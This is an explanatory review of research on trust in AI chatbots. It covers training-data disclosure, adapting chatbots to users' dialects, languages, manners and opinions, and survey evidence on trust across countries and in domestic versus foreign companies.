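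Disclosure can also lower trust. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews research on disclosing AI use and finds that people often trust a text less when told that AI helped to produce it. It cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. These experiments concern who wrote something, not what a model learned from, and a chatbot's users already know they are dealing with AI. They do show that whether disclosure raises or lowers trust depends on what the developer discloses.

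### What an honest disclosure would contain

An honest disclosure would give shares as well as totals. Llama 3's 750 billion tokens in languages other than English were only about 5% of its training data. The shares also need to cover combinations of attributes, since the 5,000 smiling white faces and 5,000 sad Black ones are balanced by race and by emotion, but not by the two together. For a language model, this would mean reporting how much of its Yoruba text is about medicine or law, and how much is scripture or machine translation.

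Disclosures should cover a chatbot's graders in the same way, because they are the closest thing it has to labellers. "People from 80 countries" could mean 9,000 Americans and 1,000 people spread over the other 79 countries, an average of fewer than 13 from each. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites an older source for the claim that Anthropic's graders were mostly white crowd workers, though this may no longer be true. Reward models score many more answers than people could, so a disclosure would also have to specify how much of the grading people did themselves and whose instructions they followed.

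The most useful thing to tell users is how well the system works for each group, because they can't learn this from even a perfectly accurate description of the data. These figures need a point of comparison, since without one the bar exam model's 93.7% looks like a success.

Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, propose that explanations of training data carry a label stating what they cannot establish, such as whether an individual prediction is correct or fair. They also want explanations to offer a next step, such as reporting a concern or asking for a human to review the case. A chatbot for tenants might tell its users:

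> About 1% of our legal training text concerns Senegal. Senegalese lawyers checked 500 answers about tenancy there and found 60% correct, compared with 95% for France. You can't judge whether a particular answer is right from the amount of text. We recommend asking a local adviser before you sign or refuse anything.

A tenant in Dakar who read this would probably trust the chatbot less than one who read that its data came from 80 countries, but her trust would more closely match the chatbot's reliability.

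In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (2026), Anik and Bunt compared short and detailed descriptions of training data with 32 participants. The detailed descriptions took more mental effort, but participants preferred them, trusted the systems more and felt that they understood them better. Anik and Bunt warn that this sense of understanding may be partly an illusion, because their test of what participants had understood was weak.

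A better test would show people a good system and a poor one, with and without the disclosure, and calculate

gain in calibration = (trust in good − trust in poor, with disclosure) − (trust in good − trust in poor, without disclosure)

Suppose that without a disclosure, people rate their trust in the good system at 4.5 out of 7 and in the poor one at 4.3. If a disclosure moves the scores to 5.0 and 3.5, the gap grows from 0.2 to 1.5 points, a gain of 1.3. If it moves them to 5.5 and 5.3, trust in both systems rises by one point, but the gain is zero because people are no better at telling them apart.

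## What happens when a chatbot adapts to the user's culture

Besides telling users about the training data, developers can adapt the chatbot itself to a particular user by changing its way of speaking, cultural knowledge or social manner.

A chatbot can adapt its language, its use of local knowledge and its manners to a user's culture, and the user may welcome one of these changes but dislike another. Suppose a woman in Lagos asks a chatbot to help her plan her father's funeral. It could answer in Nigerian Pidgin, budget for *aso ebi* (the matching cloth that relatives and guests often wear), and offer condolences and ask after the family before discussing costs. Including the cloth would prevent a serious gap in her budget, but she might find a sudden switch to Pidgin flippant.

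### Speaking like the user

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people trust and rely on an AI more when it uses their sociolect, a way of speaking associated with a particular social group. The participants were 498 Black Americans who speak African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who use Queer slang.

Each participant watched two short videos full of easily missed details, then answered hard questions about them, such as what colour a woman's watch was. An AI offered help in standard American English for one video and in the participant's sociolect for the other. Participants could click to use its response or answer on their own. Before choosing, they saw a friendly, moderately confident phrase, such as "I'd be happy to help", but not the AI's answer, so they could judge the AI only by its language. Reliance was the share of questions on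 which they accepted its help.

| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Higher with standard English (*d* = 0.12) | No significant difference (*d* = 0.08) |
| Trust | Higher with standard English (*d* = 0.19) | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher with standard English (*d* = 0.20) | No significant difference |
| Frustration | Lower with standard English (*d* = 0.21) | Lower with standard English (*d* = 0.25) |
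| Feeling of a social presence | No significant difference | Higher with slang (*d* = 0.23) |
| Preferred version | Standard English (*d* = 0.44) | No significant difference |

The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. If people's reliance typically varied by 25 percentage points around the average, a *d* of 0.12 would be a difference of 3 points. Black participants therefore had a definite preference for standard English, but it changed their behaviour only slightly.

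According to the paper's abstract, both groups relied more on the standard version, but the evidence for Queer slang speakers is weaker than this suggests (*p* = 0.09). If the language made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. This doesn't show that the two groups differ in reliance either, because their figures, 0.12 and 0.08, are close. They differ more clearly on trust, since the sociolect lowered trust among Black participants but barely changed it among Queer slang speakers.

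### Why people disliked the imitation

Some participants enjoyed the imitation. One Black participant said the AI's answers "felt more like me talking", and a Queer slang speaker wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" Others thought it sounded forced. One Black participant said it "sounds like a joke and not natural", and another disliked the idea of AI using such language, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. Some Queer slang speakers pointed out that nobody uses slang that constantly.

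Basoah and colleagues suggest that the problem is appropriation, in which outsiders take over a group's culture for their own ends. People use a sociolect partly to show that they belong to a group. An AI can't belong to it, so on this view even a perfect imitation could offend.

The comments give this explanation only limited support. The researchers labelled 1.4% of the Black participants' comments "disrespectful", compared with 5.3% of those from Queer slang speakers, whose trust did not fall. Black participants more often praised standard English for being easy to understand (15.6%) or for its formality (11.6%). Participants commented freely, so someone could feel offended without mentioning it, but the comments suggest that many people thought the standard version sounded more capable.

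That impression may come from prejudice. One Black participant said the standard version sounded intelligent and the other sounded as if it didn't "know how to speak proper English". Schools and employers have long treated the grammatical rules of African American English as mistakes. Users who have absorbed this attitude, or who have only encountered software that uses standard English, may take the sociolect as a sign of a worse chatbot.

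The quality of the imitation may matter too. GPT-4 produced the phrases, and the researchers kept those that at least four of five checkers recognised as the right sociolect. For Queer slang, they asked the model to imitate celebrities such as the drag performer RuPaul, whose way of talking on stage may differ from how most participants talk. The statistics cover only the 399 Black participants and 406 Queer slang speakers who recognised the sociolect in the AI's replies, so they may leave out some of the people who found the imitation least convincing.

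In a smaller study, *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), university students who regularly speak African American English rated recorded conversations with chatbots. Among text chatbots, the one using standard English scored best on every quality, and its lead was especially large on trustworthiness. Chatbots with the strongest dialect generally did worst. Their replies averaged more than three spellings that mimic pronunciation. Raters also remarked that most models sounded like a young man, although the instructions described a middle-aged woman.

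In speech, by contrast, raters preferred a chatbot with an African American voice and standard wording to one with a standard American voice, and found it more like themselves. A voice may be able to suggest a shared background without making the wording harder to follow or turning it into caricature. But only 12 people rated the written chatbots and 8 the spoken ones, so the result needs to be tested in a larger experiment before others build on it.

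Other research suggests that Black Americans don't reject the idea altogether. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) reports that they wanted at least the option of African American English from popular AI tools, and on average disagreed that the models' versions were offensive or mocking. This is compatible with the experiment by Basoah and colleagues, where the AI used the sociolect without being asked. People may like having the choice but resent having it made for them. They may also want a chatbot to understand their dialect without answering in it.

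### Mixing languages

Bilingual people often switch between languages within a conversation or even a sentence. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) cites a study by Bawa and colleagues in which multilingual users preferred chatbots that could mix languages. It also cites evidence that users respond poorly when the mixing is unpredictable or ungrammatical.

*Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025) tested a chatbot that spoke Spanish and English. When the bot switched languages at random, bilingual participants enjoyed the task less and found it harder. They evidently didn't object to mixing itself, since they combined the two languages in about 10% of their own utterances across all versions of the bot, as in "el fork". Random switching lacks the patterns that make bilingual speech easy to follow.

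Imitating a user's style can fail even when no particular culture is involved. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 Americans chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For half of them, the chatbot kept adjusting its style to match theirs. Such matching usually involves small words that people choose without thinking, such as pronouns and articles. These participants were less satisfied than those whose chatbot kept a fixed style (*d* = 0.35), and they rated their chatbot as less adaptive.

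Brandt and Wang think the constant changes made the chatbot seem to lack a stable character. If so, a chatbot that used a user's dialect only some of the time could do worse than one that always or never used it. By contrast, letting participants create a picture for the chatbot, an adaptation they could see and control, improved their rapport with it.

### Knowing about the user's country

Users who don't want a chatbot to sound like them may still want its answers to reflect how people live in their area. Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues (2025) tried to achieve this in *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* through cultural prompting, which means instructing a model to answer as, or for, someone from a named country. They recruited 316 people in the United States and 289 across Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua.

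Participants discussed a contested issue, such as abortion or genetically modified crops, with a chatbot based on Meta's Llama. They wrote in their own language for 10 to 15 rounds. Some got a chatbot instructed to present the arguments that different groups in their own country make. Others got a similarly balanced chatbot that didn't match their culture, and the rest got one that kept defending a single view and gave no cultural background. Before and after the conversation, everyone completed a survey measuring intercultural empathy, which is understanding of and concern for people from other cultures.

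Latin American participants were more likely than Americans to say the chatbot lacked cultural knowledge, even when it was instructed to represent their country. They also called it disrespectful more often, whichever version they used. A Brazilian complained that one answer looked like an essay for the *enem*, the national school-leaving exam. A model told to speak for Brazil may summarize Brazilian opinion in a way that no Brazilian would in conversation.

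Americans who talked to the balanced but unmatched chatbot showed more positive emotion during the conversation, which was associated with greater empathy. Latin Americans showed no such gain. Villanueva and colleagues propose that the chatbot's poor cultural fit spoiled the experience for them.

The experiment can't confirm this explanation because the two groups also differed in language. Llama learned mostly from English text, so its Spanish and Portuguese answers may have been worse in ways unrelated to culture. Some complaints were also not clearly cultural. For example, a Colombian wanted more about how modified crops affect farmers' incomes and access to foreign markets, which a reader in Iowa might also want.

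Intercultural empathy is also an odd measure of how well a chatbot fits a user's own culture. People may learn more about others from a chatbot that presents unfamiliar views, which could be why the Americans' gain came with the unmatched version. The researchers did not measure trust. They also changed the chatbot's instructions without establishing how much its knowledge improved. Their results show that telling a model to represent a country may not satisfy the people who live there, but not how those people would respond to a model with more knowledge of their country.

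Researchers could randomly assign people in Cairo to one of two chatbots that use the same Arabic, tone and company name. One would have accurate local information, such as current wedding prices and the documents a couple needs, while the other would rely on its general knowledge. Participants would then decide whether to act on each answer or pay a small sum to check it. If the better-informed chatbot earned more trust only on local questions, that would be good evidence that cultural knowledge raises trust for the right reason.

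### Acting more like a person

A chatbot's manner includes how warm, formal and talkative it is. The largest experiment on manner, reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), involved 3,500 people in ten countries. It varied how humanlike a chatbot was, but not how well it fitted each country's culture.

In the first of two studies, 1,100 people chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food, then described what made it seem human or not. They mostly mentioned practical things, such as how well the conversation flowed (32%) and how fast it replied (23%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness or a soul. About three-quarters said they would prefer a more humanlike AI.

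The researchers used these answers to design four versions of the chatbot for the second study, which included 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The most humanlike version had a local first name, varied its speed, used emojis and informal language, and showed warmth by asking follow-up questions. The least humanlike version was neutral and factual. Participants always knew they were talking to an AI.

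Afterwards they played a trust game, a standard experiment in economics, for real money. Each participant started with 100 points and could send any number of them, *x*, to the AI. The researchers tripled that amount, and the AI chose how many points, *y*, to give back. The participant therefore finished with

final points = 100 − *x* + *y*

A participant who sends 60 points keeps 40, and the AI receives 180. She finishes with 130 if the AI returns 90, but only 40 if it returns nothing. Sending points makes her vulnerable to the AI's choice, so the number she sends, *x*, measures trust through behaviour rather than a questionnaire.

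People sent almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (*d* = 0.002). Further tests ruled out an effect as large as 0.2 in either direction, so the experiment was not just too small to detect an effect of that size. Engagement did rise, and people sent the most humanlike chatbot more messages (*d* = 0.25), though some of that increase may reflect its follow-up questions, which invite a reply.

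The game has limits as a test of trust in chatbots. Participants learned that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, which gave them a reason to be wary however friendly it had been. They also had to predict whether it would share money, which is different from judging whether it gives good advice. But trust reported in questionnaires didn't rise overall either, which makes it less likely that the null result came from the game alone.

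### Brazil and Japan

Results for individual countries were less uniform. In Brazil, humanlike design made people more engaged, more willing to use the AI again, more likely to see it as a friend and more trusting by their own account. In Japan, the version with humanlike features but without the added warmth lowered self-reported trust and made people less likely to see the AI as a friend or want to use it again.

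Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may notice more readily when a humanlike machine is inauthentic because they are more familiar with such machines. Alternatively, informal language from a stranger may be more jarring in Japanese. In either case, a single friendly manner couldn't suit everyone.

The country results are exploratory, however, with only about 100 people per version in each country. The researchers compared three versions with the least humanlike one, on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. Even if humanlike design had no effect anywhere, about five of these comparisons would look significant by chance. The Brazilian and Japanese patterns each involve several related outcomes, so they may well be real, but they need to be tested in a new experiment.

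### Matching local manners

The email experiment by Sakai and colleagues comes closer to testing cultural fit, because it gave Japanese and American employees drafts in both a direct and an apologetic style. Besides the effect on people's writing, the researchers measured reliance as the share of words in the final email that came from the draft. For Japanese participants, this share was slightly higher with the apologetic draft, which suited their usual style, than with the direct one (90.4% against 86.9%, or seven words in a 200-word email). For Americans, the share was about 94% with either draft.

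Matching the style increased reliance only a little, and only in Japan. The figures also leave out the people least willing to rely on AI, since 36% of the Americans never asked for one or both drafts. Some said they wanted to express themselves, and one didn't trust AI with "very intricate matters".

A study of health workers in India found a much larger effect from changing who a chatbot seemed to speak for. For *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) interviewed 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan. ASHAs are local women who support mothers and newborns and help organise vaccinations, often with little training or supervision.

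The women compared mock-ups of four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same advice in Hindi. One told stories about a named colleague, another cited what most local ASHAs do, and a third spoke for the state health department. The last was neutral. To measure trust, the researchers showed each woman four exchanges and asked whether she would follow the advice. About half the advice was wrong. They then calculated

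calibrated trust = share of correct advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

A score of 100 points would mean following all the good advice and none of the bad. The table combines routine and more ambiguous questions, using counts calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Chatbot's voice | Comparisons won | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
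| A colleague's story | 53 of 61 | 24 of 28 | 34 of 36 | −9 points |
| What most local ASHAs do | 36 of 61 | 23 of 29 | 20 of 29 | 10 points |
| Neutral | 22 of 61 | 21 of 25 | 18 of 33 | 29 points |
| Health department | 11 of 61 | 35 of 39 | 2 of 25 | 82 points |

The women liked the colleague's voice by far the best. They said it felt like talking to another ASHA, and that they could ask it about menstruation or family planning without feeling judged. They also followed nearly all of its wrong advice. They liked the health department's voice least, but they followed almost all of its correct advice and rejected nearly all of its wrong advice. Some said the formal style made them slow down and check the advice against what they already knew.

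The voices may also have changed what the women had to judge. In one case, a mother wants to give birth in a clinic but her family objects, and the correct advice is to keep trying to persuade the family. In the health department's voice, the wrong answer was that under official guidelines, ASHAs should not insist, which a trained worker could recognise as false. In the colleague's voice, the wrong answer was that another ASHA had stopped trying, which could easily be true. Some of the difference in calibration may come from how easily the women could check each claim, rather than from its tone.

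The gap between 34 of 36 and 2 of 25 is very large, though the counts are small and the women were looking at a mock-up with no patient present. It means a chatbot can fit a community's habits so well that people stop checking it. If a health worker stops checking, the result could be a missed vaccination or a baby born at home without medical help.

### Sharing the user's opinions

Adapting to someone's culture could also mean agreeing with their values. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, tested something close to this in the United Kingdom. A thousand people, chosen to represent the population, talked with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a subject such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the subject, and to be extroverted or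 introverted.

People trusted the chatbot more, and found it warmer and more competent, when it argued for the side they already favoured. An increase of one standard deviation in agreement went with about 0.22 standard deviations more trust. A matching personality didn't help. Introverts trusted the introverted chatbot less than extroverts did, perhaps because it is harder to keep a conversation going when both sides are reserved.

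An opinion about space exploration is much narrower than a culture's values, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about culture. Eder and colleagues also cite Mehrotra and colleagues, who found that people trust an AI agent more when its values resemble their own. Together, these results make it plausible that a chatbot sharing a user's views on family or religion would gain some trust.

These results don't show that the chatbot would deserve that trust. The same model argued both sides, so people who thought the chatbot was more competent when it agreed with them were responding mainly to its position. Participants also misjudged its influence: they rated it as more persuasive when it agreed with them, but changed their minds more after it disagreed.

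Adopting a country's majority view would also leave people who disagree with it worse off. Suppose 70% of a country holds one view, and a chatbot's agreement raises a user's trust by 0.4 points while disagreement lowers it by 0.4. If the chatbot takes the majority's side, trust rises by 0.16 points on average but falls by 0.4 points among the other 30%. A national average wouldn't show that loss, and those users may already find that most institutions around them don't share their views.

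### Why imitation and competence can work against each other

The results make more sense if trust depends more on how capable a chatbot seems than on how friendly or familiar it seems. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) measured both influences by having 58 people, mostly students in Los Angeles, talk to a version of Google's Gemini whose warmth and competence varied between low, medium and high. Participants rated their trust in the chatbot and its human-likeness on seven-point scales.

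| Change in the chatbot | Effect on trust | Effect on human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, low to medium | +0.54 | +1.02 |
| Warmth, medium to high | Not significant | Not significant |
| Competence, low to medium | +1.97 | Not significant |
| Competence, medium to high | +0.34 | Not significant |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but competence had a much larger effect on trust. This fits the trust game, where the humanlike versions seemed no more competent or intelligent than the plain one. However, the gap between the two effects depends partly on how incompetent the researchers made the worst chatbot, and few people would trust a machine built to give bad answers. Between two good chatbots, a gain in competence would probably matter less.

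Imitating a user can make a chatbot seem warmer but less competent. On these figures, going from low to high warmth adds about 0.6 points of trust. If imitation produced that full gain but made a highly competent chatbot seem only moderately competent, trust would still rise by about 0.26 points. If it made the chatbot seem incompetent instead, trust would fall by about 1.7 points. The strongest written dialect in the study by Finch and colleagues may have made the chatbot seem incompetent, while the African American voice with standard wording kept the warmth with little loss of perceived competence.

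The balance also depends on whether users can see how well the chatbot performs. Basoah and colleagues hid the AI's answers, so participants had to guess its competence from the way it spoke. Someone who has watched a chatbot solve ten problems correctly may care much less about its dialect. Imitation is therefore riskiest early on, when users know little about the chatbot, which is also when developers are most tempted to use it to make a good first impression.

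Sharing a user's opinions has the clearest evidence of raising trust, but it doesn't make the chatbot more reliable. Imitating a sociolect lowered trust among Black Americans, and a more humanlike manner had no general effect on trust. Accurate local knowledge is more promising because it would make the chatbot more competent, which is a good reason to trust it. None of these experiments directly tested whether such knowledge raises trust.

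## Trust in AI across countries and in locally made systems

Surveys show relatively low trust in AI in the United States and Britain, even though their language and habits fill much of the training data. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They found that 79% of Nigerians and 76% of Indians were willing to trust AI, compared with 42% of Britons and 41% of Americans. This suggests that cultural fit is not the main reason people trust AI.

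Countries differ in many ways besides how well AI suits them, so this pattern could have several causes. Some of them would be consistent with the claim that cultural inclusion affects trust.

### What the surveys asked

The researchers, based at the University of Melbourne and partly funded by the consulting firm KPMG, asked, "How willing are you to trust AI?" The seven answers ran from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing", and they counted anyone at least "somewhat willing" as trusting. Other questions asked whether people would rely on an AI system's output or share personal information with it. These questions come close to measuring trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, although people take no risk by saying in a survey that they would.

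Each respondent answered about one randomly assigned kind of AI: generative AI (which includes chatbots), AI in healthcare, AI for hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Willingness to trust ranged from 42% for hiring to 52% for healthcare, with generative AI at 44%. Figures that pool these answers are less informative about trust in language models than they seem, because a shortage of Yoruba text, for example, greatly affects a chatbot but hardly affects a program that looks for tumours.

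In the 17 countries that the International Monetary Fund classes as emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. The groups overlap, since the share was higher in Norway, an advanced economy (54%), than in Poland, an emerging one (41%).

Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, reports a similar pattern in 2025 Ipsos polling data from 30 countries. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI products, while North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. The chapter's figures on trust at work come from Gillespie and colleagues, so they are not separate confirmation.

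The level of trust in any one country is much less certain. In the Melbourne survey, only 28% of Japanese respondents were willing to trust AI, but a United Nations Development Programme survey put trust in Japan at 65%, according to The Star's *Study* (2025).

### Trust in institutions and hope for the future

People who trust institutions in general may extend that trust to AI. Each year, the public relations firm Edelman asks people in 28 countries whether they trust business, government, the media and charities "to do what is right", and whether the next generation will be better off. The table shows answers from Edelman's *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026) alongside those from Gillespie and colleagues. The last column shows how many Melbourne survey respondents had a university degree.

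| Country | Willing to trust AI | Trust in institutions | Next generation better off | Respondents with a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79% | 72% | 65% | 78% |
| India | 76% | 74% | 53% | 87% |
| China | 68% | 80% | 56% | 76% |
| Brazil | 55% | 56% | 30% | 48% |
| Spain | 51% | 45% | 13% | 50% |
| United Kingdom | 42% | 44% | 14% | 50% |
| United States | 41% | 47% | 21% | 56% |
| Netherlands | 33% | 58% | 11% | 39% |
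| Germany | 32% | 44% | 8% | 31% |
| Japan | 28% | 38% | 14% | 57% |

Across the 24 countries in both surveys, trust in AI correlates with trust in institutions (about 0.81) and with hope for the next generation (about 0.87). Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) also links excitement about AI to people's economic outlook. But mostly the same countries lead on all three measures, so 24 country averages can't show which of them matters. Both surveys also ran online, and any bias in who answered could inflate the correlations.

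Greater trust in institutions does not always come with greater trust in AI. Dutch people trust their institutions more than Spaniards do but are much less willing to trust AI. Denmark is similar. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites a survey in which 72% of Danes trusted their country's news but only 32% trusted ChatGPT, although that was the second-highest figure for ChatGPT among the six countries surveyed.

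### A model of what predicts trust

Gillespie and colleagues used a structural equation model, which estimates several linked relationships at once, to look for predictors of trust in AI among individuals. A larger number in the table means that a belief is more closely associated with trust when the other beliefs are held constant.

| Belief or experience | Link with trust |
|---|---|
| Laws make AI safe, and organisations will use it in the public interest | 0.62 |
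| AI will bring benefits | 0.23 |
| I understand AI, can use it and have had training | 0.11 |
| AI carries risks | −0.08 |

Together these explain 79% of the differences in trust between people. That is unusually high for a survey, perhaps partly because the questions overlap. The trust score in the model includes whether people think AI is "safe and secure to use", while the strongest predictor includes whether they think current laws make AI safe. Someone with a generally favourable view of AI will say yes to both. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* also points out that the strongest predictor measures confidence in how people govern AI rather than trust in institutions in general.

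In emerging economies, 65% of people had at least moderate confidence that their government would develop and use AI in the public interest, seven points more than in advanced economies. The gap was wider for big technology companies, at 20 points (84% in emerging economies against 64% in advanced ones).

The survey didn't ask respondents how well AI handled their language or knew their country, so the model can't show whether cultural fit affects trust. Fit could also influence trust through the other predictors. A woman in Cairo who gets useful answers about Egyptian wedding costs may come to expect more benefits from AI, and her trust would then appear in the model as an effect of those expected benefits.

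### Experience and AI literacy

People in emerging economies also report using AI more. At work, 72% of employees there use it at least every few months, compared with 49% in advanced economies. They are also more likely to trust it for work (63% compared with 45%). Use and trust could each encourage the other.

Experience doesn't reliably raise trust, however. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. In Brazil, the share willing to rely on it fell from 67% to 53%. Gillespie and colleagues think the decline came from people learning more about AI's mistakes. Different people answered each survey, so the results can't show whether the new users were the ones who lost trust.

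Experience may instead affect trust because people compare AI with what they would otherwise use. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI brings greater relative gains where doctors and other services are scarce. A patient who lives four hours from the nearest clinic may compare a chatbot with no advice at all, while a patient in Amsterdam compares it with her doctor. The first patient could reasonably rely on a chatbot that the second would ignore, even if it had less information about the first patient's country than about the Netherlands.

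In emerging economies, 66% of people said they had experienced or observed AI making things fairer, compared with 43% in advanced economies. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the inclusion claim. In every country, bias or environmental damage came last among people's worries about AI. Perhaps people judge AI's fairness against that of the officials and employers they already deal with, or haven't noticed its biases.

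Knowledge of AI seems to explain less of the difference in trust. In the model, AI literacy is only weakly linked to trust. Half of respondents in emerging economies had some AI training, compared with 32% in advanced ones, and more of them said they understood AI. But most of these measures are self-assessed. On an objective question about whether common applications such as social media use AI, respondents in emerging economies did better by a smaller margin (70% against 61%).

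### Who answers, and how

Online surveys miss the many people in poorer countries who aren't online. Almost everyone in the Melbourne sample in India had some higher or vocational education, and respondents in Nigeria, Egypt and China were more urban than their countries' populations. This could raise measured trust considerably, because across the whole survey people with high incomes were about twice as likely to trust AI as people with low incomes.

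Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education. This check compares similar people, such as graduates in Lagos and graduates in Leeds, but it can't account for the opinions of farmers the survey never reached. For example, if a survey reached half of a country's adults and 79% of them trusted AI, but only 30% of the other half did, the national figure would be about 55%.

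Data on AI use also suggest that the samples are unusual. Gillespie and colleagues found more use of AI at work in emerging economies, whereas Stanford HAI reports that, across whole populations, AI adoption rises with income per person.

The samples also make cultural fit hard to judge. Many Nigerian and Indian graduates work in English, and the survey offered English as an option. For them, AI may lack local knowledge but still work well in the language they use. Their trust is therefore weak evidence of how much someone who speaks only Hausa or Santali would trust AI.

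Differences in how people answer surveys could also affect measured trust. If people in some countries tend to agree with survey statements or choose high numbers, they will seem more trusting, but they should also seem more worried about AI's risks. In emerging economies, 78% of people reported moderate or high concern about risks, almost the same as the 79% in advanced economies, and fewer felt worried (56% against 64%). A general habit of agreeing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap in trust, though it could be hiding a real difference in concern. A wish to sound modern and positive could also raise reported trust without raising reported worry.

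### Differences between people in the same country

A national average can hide differences within a country. Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbots to Confidants*, surveyed 4,641 people in seven Western countries about using AI chatbots for emotional support. The share who had done so ranged from about 20% in France, Germany and the Netherlands to 59% in Britain. Those who had used chatbots this way rated how much they trusted the chatbot, including with private information.

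The team used a statistical model to separate the effect of country from the effects of age, religion, marriage, social status and other characteristics. Country accounted for 6.1% of the variation in trust that these characteristics did not explain. People who placed themselves high on the social scale were the most positive, and people over 65 were the least positive.

Amat-Lefort and colleagues take the low figure to mean that demographics are the main source of differences in trust. It doesn't quite show that, because the other 94% also includes differences between people of the same age and status, which might come from a bad experience with a chatbot or the influence of a sceptical relative.

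British and American users were the most positive and Dutch users the least, which fits the inclusion claim because chatbots usually work best for English speakers. But Britain and the Netherlands also differ in ways other than language, such as how easily people can see a therapist. And in the Melbourne survey, which covered AI more broadly, Spaniards were more trusting than the British or the Americans.

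Nationality played a similarly small role in support for military AI, a different attitude from trust. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) studied nine countries and found that 4.8% of the variation in support lay between them. Accounting for individual attitudes, such as optimism about AI and hawkishness, reduced the differences between countries by 48%. So countries differed partly because some have more optimists or hawks than others.

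### Why national averages can't settle the matter

People in a country can have high trust in AI that fits their culture poorly, even if better fit always raises trust. Suppose researchers score users' trust from 0 to 100 and group the users by whether AI fits their language and way of life well or badly.

| | Trust with poor fit | Trust with good fit | Users with poor fit | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
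| Country A | 60 | 70 | 80% | 62 |
| Country B | 30 | 40 | 20% | 38 |

Country A's average is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 62, and Country B's is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 40 = 38. Good fit adds ten points in both countries. Country A is still far more trusting, even though AI serves it worse, because something else, such as confidence in technology companies, makes trust 30 points higher there at each level of fit. A researcher who had only the last two columns might conclude that poor fit increases trust.

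High trust in AI in Nigeria and India is therefore consistent with the claim that cultural inclusion increases trust, though it refutes the stronger claim that cultural fit outweighs all other influences on trust. Likewise, finding the highest trust in the United States wouldn't have confirmed that inclusion increases trust, because Americans might trust AI for reasons unrelated to cultural fit.

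More useful evidence would come from people in the same country whom AI serves unequally. In India, researchers could compare Hindi speakers with Santali speakers of similar income and education, surveying each group in its own language. The two groups might still differ in how they regard the state or outsiders. An experiment would avoid that problem by randomly varying how well the AI fits each participant's culture.

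### Companies at home and abroad

People may also care who made a system, regardless of how well it reflects their culture. Edelman asked respondents how much they trusted global companies headquartered in various countries "to do what is right". In all seven Asia-Pacific markets where it reports a comparison, people trusted companies from their own country more.

| Country | Companies from home | Foreign companies | Home advantage |
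|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 58% | 29% | 29 points |
| Singapore | 80% | 52% | 28 points |
| South Korea | 64% | 36% | 28 points |
| Malaysia | 77% | 59% | 18 points |
| China | 90% | 73% | 17 points |
| India | 89% | 74% | 15 points |
| Thailand | 74% | 60% | 14 points |

These gaps are more informative than a ranking of countries because the same people rated both kinds of company. Someone who tends to give high ratings will rate both highly, so most of that tendency cancels out in the gap. Trust still varies so much between countries that Chinese respondents were more likely to trust foreign companies than Japanese respondents were to trust Japanese ones.

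The question covered companies of every kind, so it can't show that a Japanese chatbot would have a 29-point lead over ChatGPT. The foreign figure is also an average across companies from as many as 14 countries. Japanese respondents might trust American companies nearly as much as Japanese ones, with distrust of companies from other countries lowering the average. Edelman advises companies on their reputations, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

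In some countries, a company's foreign origin is evidently not a barrier to trusting it with AI. In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, more than 90% of people in Nigeria and Egypt said they had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to use AI in the public interest. The survey's examples, including Google, OpenAI, Huawei and Tencent, were all foreign to both countries. In New Zealand, where these companies' products work in most people's first language, the figure was 46%.

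A poll by the consultancy Public First asked about AI more directly. It covered over 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. Many respondents thought China was ahead in AI, but overall they considered American models more trustworthy. The Next Web reports that 19% of respondents outside the United States said they did not trust an American model. People seem to judge a country's technical ability separately from its intentions.

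### National models

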